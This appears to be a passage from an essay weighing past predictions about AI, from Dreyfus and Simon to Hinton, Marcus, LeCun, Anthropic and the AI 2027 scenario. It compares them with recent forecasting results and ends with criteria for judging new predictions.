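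Dreyfus did worse on the specific ability of playing chess. He noted in 1965 that no program could play even at an amateur level, and in 1967 the program Mac Hack beat him. LLMs partly support his views. They acquired much of the background knowledge he wrote about without anyone turning it into rules, as his criticism of rules would suggest, but they did so without the body he thought necessary. Symbolic AI was also more nearly replaced than the perceptron was, because LLMs share few parts with it, though they often use symbolic programs as tools.

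"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay Marcus published in Nautilus in March 2022, doubted that scaling would continue to produce progress and argued that neural networks were too unreliable where mistakes are costly. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and the best score on the Epoch index has since risen by about 41 points. The title was wrong as a prediction of a plateau. The complaint about reliability has held up better, since even GPT-6.2 Astra often makes mistakes with ordinary office documents. Models that write and run programs have also lent some support to his proposal to combine neural networks with symbols.

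The essay is hard to score because it gives no date by which deep learning would stop improving. Later in 2022 Marcus offered a much better test, a bet on what AI would be able to do in 2029. He named five tasks, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He would lose if AI could do three of them. The proof task already looks within reach, judging by the proofs in Lean that OpenAI published in October 2026, but the cooking task still seems some way off.

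LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in a January 2022 interview that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text could usually answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. LeCun's example was public by then, so it could have entered the training data, but models also handled variations with other objects.

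LeCun was wrong about what networks can learn from text. His broader point, that text leaves out much of how the physical world behaves, is still plausible. Describing what will happen to a cup on a moving table is easier than making a robot move the table without spilling the cup. But if a sceptic cites the lack of an ability as proof of a limit and a model then acquires that ability, the argument for the limit should become less convincing, even if the sceptic can offer another example.

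### Past predictions that AI would soon succeed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They couldn't in 1985, and they still can't more than sixty years after his prediction. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell came closer with a narrower prediction in 1957, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years and far more computing power than existed in 1957. They correctly predicted that computers would master chess, but they also inferred that most other work would follow soon after, which it didn't.

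Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten. By 2026 programs matched or beat radiologists at detecting some conditions in some kinds of image. But hospitals still employ radiologists, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. A program may do worse on images from a different hospital's machines, and radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, decide which scans to do, and take responsibility for the result. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

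His mistake was to generalize from one task to a whole job. Similarly, programmers who use AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software. A prediction about a job can be wrong even when the prediction about one of its tasks is nearly right.

Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Even at Anthropic, the figure was only a little over 80% in May 2026, and outside estimates for other programmers were far lower. He was early, but closer than a sceptic who expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers.

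In 2025, Anthropic made a bolder prediction that is now close to its deadline. The company said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test, then gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. It also credited Anthropic for making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

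*AI 2027* makes many predictions with specific dates, which its authors have graded. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its authors consider the scenario's description of rapid coding automation in early 2026 accurate. The scenario also placed China's best models about six months behind America's, and the project measured a gap of about seven months.

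The scenario was wrong about politics and security. It had the Chinese government bring the country's AI companies together in mid-2026, which did not happen as far as the authors know. It also assumed that the leading American company would be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by then, and the authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is. The largest quantitative error was in its forecast of public concern about AI, which had barely changed in the survey they used.

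People who grade their own predictions can choose flattering measures. The authors removed some older predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks for mid-2025, and their estimate of the overall pace depends on how they average the rest. But they publish their calculations and admit that they might have been biased. Many of the predictions concern events before AGI. Progress could slow sharply just short of it, so a good grade for 2026 would be only weak evidence that the rest of the scenario is right.

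### Forecasts since 2022

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a low probability was unreasonable, since an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, but a series of surprises in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance.

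The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked experts how long a programming task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result was then 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, in the survey's last few days, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. The experts seem to have expected a slowdown that had not begun. Their prediction implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to the average since 2019, but the recent doubling time was about four months.

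In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd scored the forecasts himself and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he also reports that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low.

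These results are evidence against forecasts of an early plateau. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because most of the scored forecasts concern tests and other measurable trends over a year or two. Someone could predict benchmark scores accurately and still be wrong about how much work remains after models pass the benchmarks. The superforecasters in the 2026 panel, for example, expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks by 2028 but did not expect AGI until around 2047.

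### How much weight a new prediction deserves

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. A forecaster's expertise is therefore a poor reason to trust a date for AGI. These forecasters had to wait decades to find out that they were wrong, so they could not learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do.

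The famous failures also make forecasters look worse than they are. People still quote Simon and Hinton because they were so confident and so wrong, while few remember a cautious prediction that came true. The cases above show how each side tends to go wrong, but not how often. Sceptics did well when they described the limits of a specific method, such as a one-layer network or a program made of hand-written rules. They did badly when they assumed that nobody would extend the method, or predicted that it would never acquire a particular ability. Optimists were often right about which abilities machines would gain, but expected them too soon and assumed that machines would then take over whole jobs.

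People can keep claiming that today's systems are missing something until AGI arrives, whatever the benchmarks show, and others can keep claiming that AGI is coming however long it takes. Either claim deserves more weight when its supporters name a system, an ability and a date. Marcus's bet meets this standard, and so does Redwood Research's precise version of Anthropic's prediction. The view held by 76% of respondents in the AAAI survey does not, because they gave no date and didn't have to name what was missing.
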